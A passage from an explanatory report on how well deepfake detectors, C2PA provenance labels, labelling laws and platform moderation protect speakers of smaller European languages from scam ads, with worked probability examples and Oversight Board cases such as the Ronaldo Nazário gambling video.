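| ssl_aasist | 11% | 93% | 59% | 5% | 92% |
| nes2net | 6% | 63% | 1% | under 1% | 97% |

Ten of the 11 detectors caught a larger share of Hungarian fakes than of English ones, and nine caught a larger share of Slovenian fakes than of English ones. A platform that used nes2net would miss nearly every Slovenian fake in this collection, but it would also miss most of the English ones.

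Borodin and colleagues report a higher average recall in the 45 low-resource languages than across all 66 languages for ten of 11 detectors, yet they write that several detectors did noticeably worse in low-resource languages. The detector tcm_add, for instance, caught 51 per cent of fakes in the low-resource languages, which implies about 34 per cent in the other 21.

This does not show that speakers of those languages are better protected, because the collection contains no genuine speech. A detector that catches nearly all Slovenian fakes might also flag nearly all genuine Slovenian speech, as in the example where every Slovenian clip scored 20 points too high. This is a likely problem with the detector aasist3, which had an EER of 41 per cent on the English and Chinese collections and so was already flagging about two in five genuine clips there.

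The software used to make the fakes also varied between languages. The English fakes came from four programs and the Slovenian ones from a single program, which may have been easier to detect. Borodin and colleagues therefore compared pairs of languages whose fakes came from the same program. Danish and Welsh fakes both came from Piper, yet aasist3 caught almost all the Danish fakes and almost none of the Welsh, while nes2net did the opposite.

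Even these pairs don't isolate the effect of language. The researchers used each program's default voice for each language, so the Danish and Welsh fakes probably differ in speaker and in the recordings used to make each voice. They also chose the pairs as illustrations, so the typical gap must be smaller.

Researchers could run a better-controlled test by recording bilingual people reading equivalent scripts in Slovene and English on the same microphone. They would clone each person's voice in both languages with the same software, compress all the clips in the same way and run one detector at one threshold. Any remaining difference in recall or false positives would be much harder to attribute to the speaker, the generator or the recording. The generator could still be responsible if it produces worse speech in Slovene than in English, but scammers who use it have the same problem.

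### Removing language from the representation

If language information in the representation misleads the classifier, one remedy is to remove it. Kim, Um and Kim (2026) did this in *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection*, using the same six languages as Phukan and colleagues but an earlier collection of fakes.

Their method needs a second program, one that identifies languages. It describes each clip with 256 numbers that place similar languages close together. Using only genuine speech in the training languages, Kim and colleagues calculated how well these 256 numbers predict the 2,048 numbers in the detector's representation. The prediction rule is a matrix W:

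W = (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹GᵀX

G holds the language descriptions of the genuine training clips, X holds the representations of the same clips and I is the identity matrix. The constant λ keeps the weights small, so that the rule doesn't follow accidents in the data. For every clip, genuine or fake, they then subtracted the predicted part:

new representation = x − gW

where x is the clip's representation and g its language description. The classifier trains on what remains.

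A toy example shows why this could help. Suppose a single number describes each clip, genuine Hindi clips have a value of 2, genuine Thai clips have a value of 5, and synthesis adds 1 in either language. A classifier trained on Hindi would put its threshold at 2.5 and flag every genuine Thai clip as fake. After subtracting 2 from the Hindi clips and 5 from the Thai ones, genuine clips are at 0 and fakes at 1, so a threshold of 0.5 works for both languages. For a language outside the training data, the program estimates how much to subtract based on how close that language is to the ones in the data. Fitting this estimation rule on genuine speech alone is meant to keep it from subtracting the signs of synthesis.

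The method cut the average equal error rate (EER) across six pretrained models by 9 to 17 per cent, depending on how many languages were in the training data. With two training languages, the average fell from 9.83 to 8.19 per cent. The largest cut was 45 per cent, from 9.67 to 5.30, for XLS-R trained on one language from mainland South-East Asia and one from the islands. The EER rose for some combinations of related languages. When XLS-R was trained on one language and tested on another from the same region, its EER rose from 3.33 to 4.05 per cent, perhaps because the subtraction also removed something useful.

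Kim and colleagues' results are also the best evidence that language matters when training data are narrow. Before the correction, XLS-R's error after training on one language was 3.33 per cent within a region, but 11.72 per cent between South Asian and South-East Asian languages. For all six models, error rose with the distance between languages. Distance from the training languages may therefore matter more than the number of speakers. If so, a detector trained only on English and German would leave Hungarian at greater risk than Danish.

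Training on languages from different regions lowered the EER more than orthogonalization did. XLS-R trained on two languages from the same region had an EER of 10.82 per cent, which orthogonalization reduced to 6.44 per cent. Training on one South Asian and one South-East Asian language gave 3.03 per cent without orthogonalization. A platform that can collect labelled speech in a few very different languages should probably do that first.

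These figures are also EERs, so they do not show whether one threshold would work for all six languages. It might, because the subtraction brought the average genuine clips in different languages 44 to 70 per cent closer together, as in the toy example.

### Why most flagged ads would be honest

When scams are rare, a detector with an EER of 5 per cent flags far more honest ads than scams. Suppose a platform receives a million ads, of which one in 1,000 is a scam, and assume for now that every scam uses a synthetic voice and no honest ad does. The detector misses 5 per cent of the scams and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ads, so it catches 950 of the 1,000 scams but also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 honest ads. Only about 2 per cent of the 50,900 ads it flags are scams, and reviewers would have to check about 54 flagged ads to find each one.

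For half of the flagged ads to be scams, the false positive rate would have to fall 50-fold, to about 0.1 per cent, with recall still at 95 per cent. A threshold strict enough for that would miss more scams, and the EER does not show how many. Benchmarks would be more useful to platforms if they reported recall at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent in each language.

Many honest advertisers use AI voices. A furniture chain may use one to dub its ad into Slovene because the market is too small to justify hiring an actor. If 10 per cent of the honest ads in the example had synthetic voices, even a perfect detector would flag 99,900 of them along with the 1,000 scams, and about 99 per cent of the flagged ads would still be honest. Showing that a voice is synthetic does not prove fraud, even if it is cloned from a real presenter, because the presenter may have agreed to its use.

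Detection works much better on ads that already look suspicious. Suppose other checks have picked out 1,000 ads that promote cures or investments, and 200 of them are scams. If none of the 800 honest ads uses an AI voice, the same detector flags 190 scams and 40 honest ads, so 83 per cent of the flagged ads are scams. But, as with face matching, the detector can help only if those checks pick out the Hungarian ad first.

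None of these public tests covers the detectors that Meta, YouTube or TikTok use on ads. Those detectors may be better than the public ones, since the companies have far more audio in far more languages, but the companies may hardly use them on ads. Using a detection tool, the Deepfakes Analysis Unit found signs of synthesis in the audio of the Slovenian arthritis video, so the language did not prevent detection in that case. To test whether Meta's review can do the same, investigators could add cloned Slovene and English versions of one consenting bilingual presenter to the scheduled ads they submit and cancel.

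## Provenance labels and what their absence tells a viewer

When someone makes or publishes a clip, a provenance label records whether software made it, while a detector has to work this out afterwards. The two main forms of label are signed metadata, which sits in the file next to the picture and sound, and watermarks, which are part of the picture or sound itself.

### How signed metadata works

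The best-known standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose participants include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta and Sony. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, calls the signed record a manifest. If Slovenian public television used the standard for *Tarča*, an episode would go through four steps:

1. **Capture.** The camera starts a manifest that records the device and the time, and signs it.
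2. **Editing.** The editing software adds each change. IBC's *Stamping Your Content* (2025), a presentation from a broadcasting trade show, lists cropping, noise reduction, subtitles, dubbing and translation among the changes it can record.
3. **Signing.** The broadcaster's software calculates a hash of the finished file, which is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It signs the hash and the edit history with a private key that only the broadcaster has.
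4. **Verification.** A platform's or viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It then checks the signature against the broadcaster's public certificate, and looks for that certificate on a list of trusted signers.

If a scammer alters Erika Žnidaršič's mouth movements in a signed episode, the video no longer matches the hashes in its manifest. The scammer can't sign the new version as the broadcaster without the private key, but can delete the manifest and post an ordinary unsigned file.

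A valid signature proves that the certificate's owner signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that anything in the video is true. The signer may also be software rather than the broadcaster, so an add-on from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation sign as well. Kaptur (2026) reports that a draft statement from the music, entertainment, advertising and news industries calls for both signatures in every tool. A presenter could use the second signature to confirm an endorsement, which would establish consent in a way that face matching cannot.

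Genuine files can also fail the check. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news, gives an example in *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers*: the Canadian broadcaster CBC signed a news image with an older certificate that no longer validates. Canon sells news organisations a system that adds a trusted timestamp, which can show that a certificate was valid when the file was signed (Canon, 2026).

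### How watermarks work

A generator adds a watermark as it makes the picture or sound. In a simple version, it makes half of an image's pixels one step brighter and the other half one step darker, following a secret pattern that looks random. The detector uses the same pattern to find the two halves, then subtracts the average brightness of the darkened half from that of the brightened half. The result should be about two steps for a marked image and about zero for an unmarked one.

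The two halves also differ by chance, typically by

2σ ÷ √N

where σ is the standard deviation of the pixels' brightness and N is the number of pixels. With σ at 50 and a million pixels, the chance difference is about 0.1, so a result of 2 is unmistakable. If someone crops the image to 10,000 pixels, the chance difference grows to 1, and a result of 2 is much less convincing. Modern watermarks use neural networks to hide and read more complicated patterns, but they too need enough of the original material to survive.

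Finding a watermark shows that a particular generator made or altered at least part of a clip, but not who used the generator or whether the person in the clip agreed. Failing to find one rules out very little, because a detector detects only the watermark it was built to read.

### How labels get lost

Platforms usually compress uploaded videos, which changes the files. The software may drop the manifest or keep it with a hash that no longer matches. A screenshot or screen recording is a new file with no manifest. Watermarks survive these changes better, but heavy compression, cropping or deliberate noise can make them unreadable.

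The two techniques can also work together. The explanatory website imgkey calls the exact hash a "hard binding" and a watermark or fingerprint a "soft binding". If a file loses its manifest, software can read the watermark and use it to find a stored copy. This helps an honest broadcaster whose video has passed through several apps, but not when a generator never added a label. Anyone running open-source software on their own computer can remove the part that adds one.

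### When a missing label means something

In each of two hypothetical markets, viewers see 1,000 clips of a newsreader, of which 100 are fake. The fakes never carry the broadcaster's signature. In one market, 80 per cent of the genuine clips still carry it when viewers see them, and in the other 5 per cent do.

| | 80% signed | 5% signed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine and signed | 720 | 45 |
| Genuine and unsigned | 180 | 855 |
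| Fake and unsigned | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that an unsigned clip is fake | 36% | 10.5% |

Before a viewer checks for a signature, the chance that a clip is fake is 10 per cent in either market. If the clip has no signature, that chance rises to 36 per cent in the first market but hardly changes in the second. If viewers in the second market rejected every unsigned clip, they would reject 855 genuine clips for every 100 fakes.

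The general rule, if no fake is signed, is

odds of a fake after finding no signature = odds before ÷ (1 − s)

where s is the share of genuine clips that reach viewers with a signature. At 80 per cent, the odds become five times as high. At 5 per cent, they become 1.05 times as high. If only one clip in 1,000 is fake to begin with, an unsigned clip has just a 0.5 per cent chance of being fake even in the first market, so a platform could not block ads for this reason alone.

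Labels lost before a clip reaches viewers lower s, the share of genuine clips that arrive with a label. If a broadcaster signs 80 per cent of its clips but half of those lose their signatures on upload, s is 40 per cent. The chance that an unsigned clip is fake is then 16 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if no signatures were lost.

A valid signature from the broadcaster is useful in both markets, because all 45 signed clips in the second market are genuine. A broadcaster can therefore protect its own clips by signing them long before most others sign theirs, but viewers can treat unsigned clips as suspicious only once nearly everyone signs.

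### How many files carry labels

Real adoption is far below the 5 per cent in the example, at least for news photographs. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly survey of news sites, analysed 7,350 pictures from 477 sites in November 2026 and found C2PA data in 0.54 per cent of the pictures, or about 40. With s at 0.0054, a missing signature multiplies the odds of a fake by 1.005.

For an earlier run, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists 15 signed images from July: six signed by OpenAI, four by IPTC itself, three by Adobe and two by the design company Canva. None was signed by a news organisation or a camera maker. OpenAI's six were probably AI-generated illustrations, so a viewer who took any label as a sign of a real photograph would often have been wrong. One file had changed after signing, and another had an expired certificate.

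Many sites also remove the information that photographers and agencies add. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) reports that 89.3 per cent of the pictures sampled in September had no embedded metadata. Some publishers strip it, and so do some of the networks that resize and deliver their images. A newsroom gains little from buying cameras that sign their photos if its website deletes the signatures.

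The survey covers only the lead photographs of news articles, and labels may be more or less common on video. *France Télévisions leads the way with operational adoption of C2PA* (Rat, 2025) describes the French public broadcaster as the first to use the standard systematically every day. According to IPTC, it publishes signed copies of its 1pm and 8pm news programmes on a special page of its news site. On that page, s could be close to 100 per cent, but for clips of the same newsreader on Facebook it depends on whether France Télévisions signs those copies too and whether Facebook keeps the signatures.

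Signing everything from the camera to the viewer's screen is much harder. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, 小寺 (2026) explains that specialised news-editing software doesn't support the C2PA standard and that broadcasters also need compatible servers and encoders. But the equipment is improving. In 2025 Sony introduced the first camcorder that records C2PA data in its video files, and a year later it demonstrated a near-live newsroom system with Reuters (Sony, 2026). Version 2.3 of the standard covers live broadcasts (Advanced Television, *Irdeto joins C2PA*, 2026).

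Impersonation is a simpler problem, because viewers only need to know whether the broadcaster published the clip. A station could sign each finished programme and every clip it posts without replacing its cameras.

### Is there an English-language bias?

The standard works the same way in every language, since a Slovene video is no harder to hash than an English one. Any disadvantage for smaller languages would have to come from adoption, how platforms display labels, or how well viewers understand them.

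The evidence does not show that English-language markets adopt provenance labels first. The first broadcaster to sign its daily news works in French. IPTC (2026) reports that a Japanese broadcaster has used C2PA in production for a year. Suspilne Ukraine, the Ukrainian public broadcaster, has begun with photographs and plans to add audio and video. Canon offered its signing system first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

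IPTC also keeps a list of news publishers whose identity it has verified. The first participants were the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, both from countries where English dominates. The next were WDR and Deutsche Welle in Germany, AFP and France Télévisions in France, the Norwegian news agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Of these eight, only NTB works mainly in a language with few speakers. But all eight come from wealthy countries, so money may explain the pattern better than language.

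Suspilne needed outside help to start. A grant from BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two cameras and some digital services, and SSL.com provided free certificates. A regional broadcaster without such partners might have to wait, whether it works in Slovene or English.

A small market may even have an advantage. If one public broadcaster makes most of a country's television news, it could move that country from the right-hand column of the table towards the left by signing everything. In the United States, hundreds of local stations would have to do the same.

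English-language publishers have no clear lead in Metawatch's country ranking either. It scores how well news sites preserve captions, credits and copyright details, a rough guide to whether C2PA data would survive. In November, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands, France and Latvia all scored higher than the United States. The order is unreliable, though, because Latvia's score of 13.2 comes from seven publishers and the American score fell from 18.1 to 12.9 in a month.

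IPTC publishes the full results of every run, so the same data could eventually support a direct comparison of languages. But the latest run included only about 40 signed pictures, so a single newsroom could change the result for a language.

### Whether viewers see and understand the label

A platform can read a manifest without showing it to anyone. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee, but membership does not oblige a company to display labels, so it is weak evidence of what a user in Ljubljana sees.

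Meta's independent Oversight Board has repeatedly asked Meta to use C2PA more widely. Its *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* repeats the recommendation and asks that labels be "clearly and consistently visible" whenever provenance details are available. The repeated requests suggest that Meta does not yet do this well even in English.

Symbols can reduce the need for translation. Suspilne uses a "cr" mark that opens a panel with the details, and FEDIL's *AI Act update* (2026) links to EU icons for AI-generated content. But someone still has to translate the panel and explain the symbol. A Hungarian who has never heard of Content Credentials may take "cr" for a copyright notice.

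An investigator could check all this in an afternoon with one clip signed by a broadcaster and one marked by a generator, both used with the consent of anyone shown. The investigator would upload each clip as an ordinary post and as an ad, since ads may go through different software, then view them with the app set to Slovene and then to English, and download the files. For each combination, the investigator would record whether the label survived, whether the app displayed it, and in which language.

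*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* reports a study in which 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway saw previews of news articles, some with a provenance label. The labels made the images seem more credible and increased trust in the source.

That helps broadcasters, but a scam ad has no broadcaster's label, so labels protect viewers from it only if they notice that one is missing. Researchers could test this better by telling one group of viewers that their broadcaster signs 80 per cent of its clips and another group that it signs 5 per cent. If viewers understand labels, the first group should become much more suspicious of unsigned clips and the second hardly any more suspicious. The experiment should also include an AI video with a valid signature from its generator, in case people trust the symbol without reading who signed.

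### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a form that software can read, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act (Cobalt, 2026). Generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty (Steptoe, 2026).

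Since that date, the marking duty has covered both old and new generators. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026). According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the code, which sets out practical steps, is voluntary, but labelling deepfakes is mandatory.

The law makes no distinction between large and small languages, but enforcement may differ between countries because national authorities may interpret the duties differently (Ropes & Gray, 2026). But a company that makes AI generators is unlikely to build a separate product for each country, so pressure from one strict authority could improve marking throughout the EU.

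India's rules give platforms more of the responsibility. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) describes February 2026 amendments that require labels and provenance information on synthetic material. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their content is synthetic, check the answers by technical means and label synthetic content, according to Chambers and Partners (2026). Platforms have three hours to remove unlawful content, or two in sexual and impersonation cases (Outlook India, *AI, Anonymity and Accountability*, 2026), whereas TikTok took about six weeks to remove the fake David Taylor-Robinson content.

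### Why scammers can ignore it

Someone already committing fraud has little reason to obey a labelling law. A scammer can use a generator that adds no marks, strip the marks from one that does, or tick the box for "not synthetic". Authorities can fine the company behind a well-known generator, but they can't fine a scammer who uses a burner page until they find out who that person is.

The laws will mostly affect honest advertisers, so scams will be less likely to carry a label. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 ads made with AI, of which 100 are scams, and that 90 per cent of the honest ads are labelled but only 10 per cent of the scams are. Of the 820 labelled ads, 10 would be scams, or about 1 per cent. Of the 180 unlabelled ads, 90 would be scams, or half. A "made with AI" label would then be a sign that an ad was probably honest, and viewers who treated it as a warning would suspect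 the wrong ads.

A platform could use this by looking for ads that seem synthetic but carry no mark. It would need a detector to find them, and the detector would wrongly flag some honest ads. Suppose the platform also received 9,000 honest ads made without AI, and the detector flagged 5 per cent of them. Those 450 ads would join the 180 already in the group, and the share of scams would fall from half to 14 per cent. That is still about 12 times the share among the marked AI ads in the example. The approach works only where honest advertisers mark their AI ads, so it would be less useful in a country with weak compliance.

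### Confirming the person instead

A viewer who can't learn anything from the file can still check whether the doctor exists and recommends the product. Many countries have public registers of doctors, and anyone can search those of Britain's General Medical Council and the Danish Patient Safety Authority online by name. A register can't confirm that a doctor recommends the product, so the viewer may also need to check with the hospital or look at official accounts.

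| Check | Clone of a real doctor | Invented doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Finds the doctor, so the ad seems more credible | Finds nobody, unless a real doctor shares the name |
| Hospital's official phone line | Exposes the fake | Exposes the fake if the ad names a hospital |
| Doctor's verified account | Shows no endorsement, or a warning | Probably doesn't exist |

Viewers need to find the phone number or account themselves, since a scammer can put a false one in the ad.

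The arithmetic for checking an official account is the same as for checking for a signature. Suppose a presenter announces 95 per cent of her genuine endorsements on her verified account. If a product isn't there, the odds that the endorsement is fake are 20 times what they were before the viewer checked. She can reach that level just by posting consistently, whereas signatures would require advertisers to sign their clips and platforms to keep the signatures. A hospital can cover every product at once with a blanket rule against its doctors selling medicine online, like the one in Taipei.

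These checks work as well in Slovene as in English, but they depend on the viewer already having some doubt. The two Danish men who trusted the fake Søren Brostrøm had no reason to look him up.

Originator Profile, a Japanese system, could automate part of the check by confirming that the organisation named on a website runs it. PPC Land (2026) reports that Japan's two largest newspapers have built it into their publishing systems. The system could expose the cloned news pages that many scam ads lead to. Developers have also tested it in the automated auctions that sell advertising space, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Asia-Pacific 2026-05-21* (2026). Until most honest sites have a profile, a missing one means as little as a missing signature, but an ad exchange could require one from anyone who claims to be a newspaper or a hospital.

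## Human review, user reports and advertiser checks

When automated checks miss a fake endorsement, someone has to report it, and someone at the platform needs the authority to remove it. The Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, a 2025 decision on an appeal against Meta, describes how both steps failed for one of the world's best-known footballers.

### Ronaldo Nazário and the gambling app

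In September 2024 a Facebook user posted a video in which Ronaldo Nazário, the retired Brazilian footballer, appeared to urge people to download a game called Plinko. His lips did not match the words. The video also showed crude AI-generated pictures of a schoolteacher, a bus driver and a grocery worker, with the average Brazilian salary for each job. The cloned voice claimed that players could earn more from the game. The download link led to a different game, Bubble Shooter.

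The post had more than 600,000 views, and users reported it over 50 times. One user reported it as a scam and appealed when nothing happened, but Meta prioritised neither the report nor the appeal for human review. Someone had also paid to promote the post as an ad. Meta disabled the ad for breaking its advertising rules but left the original post online, because disabling an ad did not trigger a check of the original post. Meta removed the post only after the Board took up the case.

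The post never carried an AI label. Meta explained that the file contained none of the industry's standard markers and that the user had not declared the video as AI-made. The Board thought the mismatched lip movements and poor image quality should have been enough for Meta to label it.

Meta lets only its specialised teams enforce the rule against posing as a famous person to defraud people. The "at-scale" reviewers, who handle most reports, could not have removed the video as a fake endorsement, however obvious it was.

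Meta gave the Board two reasons. Establishing that the celebrity did not endorse the product takes expertise, and at-scale reviewers' idea of a fake persona "could vary across regions", which would make enforcement inconsistent. The Board replied that some fakes, including this one, are obvious enough for any reviewer to spot with a list of signs, such as a mismatch between sound and lips. Celebrities whose genuine endorsements Meta removed by mistake would often have other protection, such as a contact at the company or cross-check, Meta's system of extra review for prominent accounts.

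The Board also concluded that Meta was probably letting through many scams to avoid removing a few genuine endorsements. It based this conclusion on public reporting, not on Meta's figures, and Meta disputed many of the Board's claims, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough*.

Meta's worry about regional variation is a weak reason to stop reviewers who know a region from acting on fake endorsements. Suppose reviewers in ten countries would catch between 50 and 90 per cent of the fakes they see. Their enforcement would be uneven, but they would still catch more than if a rule stopped all of them from acting. A Slovenian reviewer is also more likely than a central specialist team to know that Erika Žnidaršič doesn't sell arthritis cream. The specialists would still be useful for harder cases, where the fake is convincing and the person does advertise products.

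Fame did not guarantee protection. When the Board searched Meta's ad library for "Plinko app", it found over 3,900 active ads, about 3,500 of them with videos. Several of the videos used similar AI-generated endorsements, including deepfakes of Cristiano Ronaldo. The Board also found deepfakes of Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, in unpaid posts. The Nazário video was aimed at Brazil, a country of more than 200 million people. But it went up a month before Meta began its face-matching trial, so Meta might catch a similar ad now.

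### What Meta has changed

In its formal response, *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025), Meta said it still enforced the rule only when someone escalated a case to its specialists. It was assessing whether it could apply the rule more widely, and repeated that identifying a celebrity can take regional expertise.

By the end of 2025, Meta had reworded the rule to also cover unauthorised use of a famous person's image to defraud people. It was working on tools that would let human reviewers match faces in celeb-bait. Such tools could solve the recognition problem by letting a reviewer anywhere identify the woman in the video as a Slovenian newsreader, but only if she is enrolled. Meta still listed the Board's recommendation as "Assessing Feasibility".

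Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says it has committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80 per cent of the 326 Board recommendations Meta had answered by the end of 2025. The Nazário recommendation fits that description, although Meta had not reported giving ordinary reviewers the power the Board asked for.

Two other recommendations that Meta was still working on could affect scams. The Board wants reviewers to see every picture in a multiple-image post before they decide, even if the system sends them only one. If the current practice also applies to ads, it would help scammers who hide a product behind nine harmless pictures of furniture. The Board also wants warning labels on manipulated media to appear in the user's chosen app language. Meta says it is implementing this in part and has to set priorities for translation. This puts users of lower-priority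 languages at a direct disadvantage, but only for fakes that get a label.

### Which reports a person reads first

Meta ranks content for human review by how severe the possible harm is, how likely the content is to break the rules, and how viral it is. Ranking by virality could put small countries at a disadvantage. About 22,000 people saw the Slovenian arthritis video, roughly 1 per cent of the country's population. A post that reached the same share of Americans would have about 3.4 million viewers.

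Suppose a platform scores posts by multiplying the chance that each is a scam by its number of viewers, treating all scams as equally severe. The Slovenian video, with a 90 per cent chance of being a scam, scores 19,800. An American post with 600,000 viewers and a 30 per cent chance scores 180,000, so the reviewer sees it first. If the platform instead used the share of each country's population that saw the post, the Slovenian video would score about 18 times as high as the American one.

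Ranking by the number of viewers can be fair, because a reviewer with time for only one of the two posts protects more people on average by checking the American one. But if the same queue serves every country and never empties, Slovenian posts could wait indefinitely. Separate queues for each language would prevent this. Meta does not say in its update whether it measures virality relative to country size, or whether languages share a queue.

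High virality did not help the post in the Nazário case either. It had 600,000 views and 50 reports but stayed at the back of the queue, so its score for severity or likelihood must have been low, or the ranking worked badly in some other way.

### Moderators per language

The DSA requires very large platforms to publish their moderators' language expertise, so outsiders can compare staffing across the EU. In the first round of reports, six companies had the most moderators for English, followed by German and French, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). X and LinkedIn listed no moderators for Danish.

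Trindade Pereira reported that TikTok had 6,354 people moderating content in the EU in the first half of 2024. Six covered Estonian, eight covered Croatian and also had to handle Serbian, and none were dedicated to Maltese or Irish. The lack of Irish moderators probably matters less than X's lack of Danish ones, because scammers can reach people in Ireland in English.

Estonia has about 1.4 million people, so its six moderators come to 4.3 per million. Croatia's eight come to about 2.1 per million. TikTok's total, divided by the EU's 450 million people, is 14 per million. Some of those moderators don't work in a particular language, so they also serve Estonians. If they made up half of the total, which is only a guess, Estonia would have about 11 moderators per million people counting both groups, much closer to the EU-wide figure than 4.3.

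The number of moderators per resident is also a poor measure of staffing, because moderators' workload depends on how much people post. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* instead compares the number of moderators with the volume of content in each language. It finds large disparities in which languages platforms cover and in how many moderators they have relative to that volume.

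The study's clearest gaps are on smaller platforms rather than in one set of languages. About 16 million EU users of X (14 per cent of its EU total), 8 million of LinkedIn (16 per cent) and 7 million of Snapchat (7 per cent) had no moderators for their national language, according to The Media Leader. Meta, YouTube and TikTok had moderators for nearly all official EU languages. These figures come from reports published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, so they may be out of date.

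Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic also had fewer moderators relative to their content than English across the platforms, even though each has hundreds of millions of speakers. Advertising revenue might explain the pattern better than the number of speakers, but it would not explain why X and LinkedIn had no moderators for Danish.

INACH, a network of organisations that monitor online hate speech, compared more recent reports by Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube, from late 2024 and early 2025, and found that moderation capacity in less widely spoken languages was still limited. Meta has since cut its EU moderation staff by 23 per cent, from about 7,700 to about 5,900, between two reports in 2026, according to Social Media Today. If the cuts were spread evenly, a team of four would lose one person and find it much harder to cover holidays than a team of 100 that lost 23.

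### What the headcounts miss

A small team can have as many moderators per report as a large one and still have too few to cover reports around the clock. If six people each work 40 hours a week, and their shifts are spread across all 168 hours, an average of 1.4 people are on duty at any time, before allowing for holidays and illness.

A sudden scam campaign can delay review much longer in a small market than in a large one, even if moderators in both are equally busy. Suppose each moderator can check 100 reports a day. A large market has 100 moderators and receives 8,000 reports a day, while a small one has two moderators and receives 160, so both teams work at 80 per cent of capacity. If a campaign then adds 400 reports in each market, the large team can clear them within a day because it has room for 2,000 more. The small team has room for only 40 more a day and needs ten days, by which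 time the scammer may have spent the whole advertising budget.

Machine translation could remove much of this difference by letting the large team help. It should work well on scripts that scammers have translated into many languages, such as the one about why the pharmacies are silent. It is less useful for recognising people. A reviewer who reads a perfect English transcript of the Slovenian video still doesn't know that Erik Brecelj operates on cancer patients, although a translated web search would show it.

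Headcounts also leave out automated review. Social Media Today links the fall in Meta's staff to the company's plans to replace moderators with AI systems. If software makes most decisions, a language with six moderators could be protected well or very poorly, depending on how well the software works in that language. DFRLab notes that some human work does not depend on language. A moderator does not need to read the ads to see that a page called "Ectogenic Pedaliaceae" has run 16 health ads.

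The published figures do not show who handles ads, who handles ordinary posts, or who can remove a fake endorsement. In an analysis of the big platforms' reports, the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs complains of a lack of transparency about who moderates content and how. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), platforms had to publish their first reports in a common format in February 2026. The common format should at least make the headcounts easier to compare.

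For scams, a more useful figure would be the time from the first report of an ad to its removal, broken down by language. Investigators who already track matched ads day by day could measure this by reporting them all within an hour of each other. They should report each ad the same number of times, because an ad in a large market will otherwise attract more reports.

### When the victim cannot file a report

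Divya Perumal, the Auckland ophthalmologist whom scammers paired with a television journalist in a fake ad, never reached a reviewer. According to SmarterArticles, Meta's reporting form required the web address of a post, but the fake was only a paid promotion, with no ordinary post address. She also contacted the police, the online safety agency Netsafe and two professional bodies for eye doctors. Meta's ad library gives every ad an identification number, so Meta could have asked for that instead.

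Perumal speaks English and lives in a rich country, but she could not complete the form, so a moderator's language skills would not have helped her. A Hungarian doctor would be unable to complete it for the same reason.

The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* describes a deepfake posted in November 2025 that made a Scottish councillor appear to excuse rape by refugees. She and another person reported it as bullying, and both appealed, but no human reviewed it. When the Board drew Meta's attention to the video, the company decided that it broke no rules and needed no AI label. In September 2026 the Board ordered its removal as hate speech, although a minority disagreed. The video was not a scam, so Meta was applying different rules, but this is another case where an English-speaking local figure's own report did not reach a reviewer.

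The Oversight Board has raised a similar problem with sexualised deepfakes. People who are not public figures often have to find and report the fakes themselves, according to MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026). Doctors are in much the same position. In its April 2026 policy framework, described by SmarterArticles, the American Medical Association says that monitoring for impersonation should not be left to individual physicians.

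Reporting illegal content to Meta will soon become easier in the EU. In 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not give users a simple way to do this (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). Meta then offered changes, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026, giving the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

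The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users will reach Meta's reporting tool in two clicks instead of the current 11 to 20. They will choose a category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation, and the form will fill in the web address for logged-in users. If the automatic address also works for ads without a post address, it would solve Perumal's problem, though only for people in the EU.

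Requiring fewer clicks could greatly increase the number of completed reports. If one in ten people gives up at each click, 81 of every 100 who start a report will finish it if it takes two clicks, 31 if it takes 11 and 12 if it takes 20. In a small country, where fewer people see each ad, the longer process could easily mean that nobody reports it.

More reports help only if Meta acts on them. In *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, the European consumer organisation BEUC draws on evidence from 13 national groups and says that Meta "rejected nearly 43% of ads that were flagged as illegal". The wording is ambiguous, but BEUC presents the figure as a failure, so it presumably means that Meta rejected the reports and left the ads up. BEUC also criticises TikTok and Google. Its statement doesn't break the figure down by country, but the 13 groups'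 evidence might make that possible if they reported similar ads.

### The European Commission's findings

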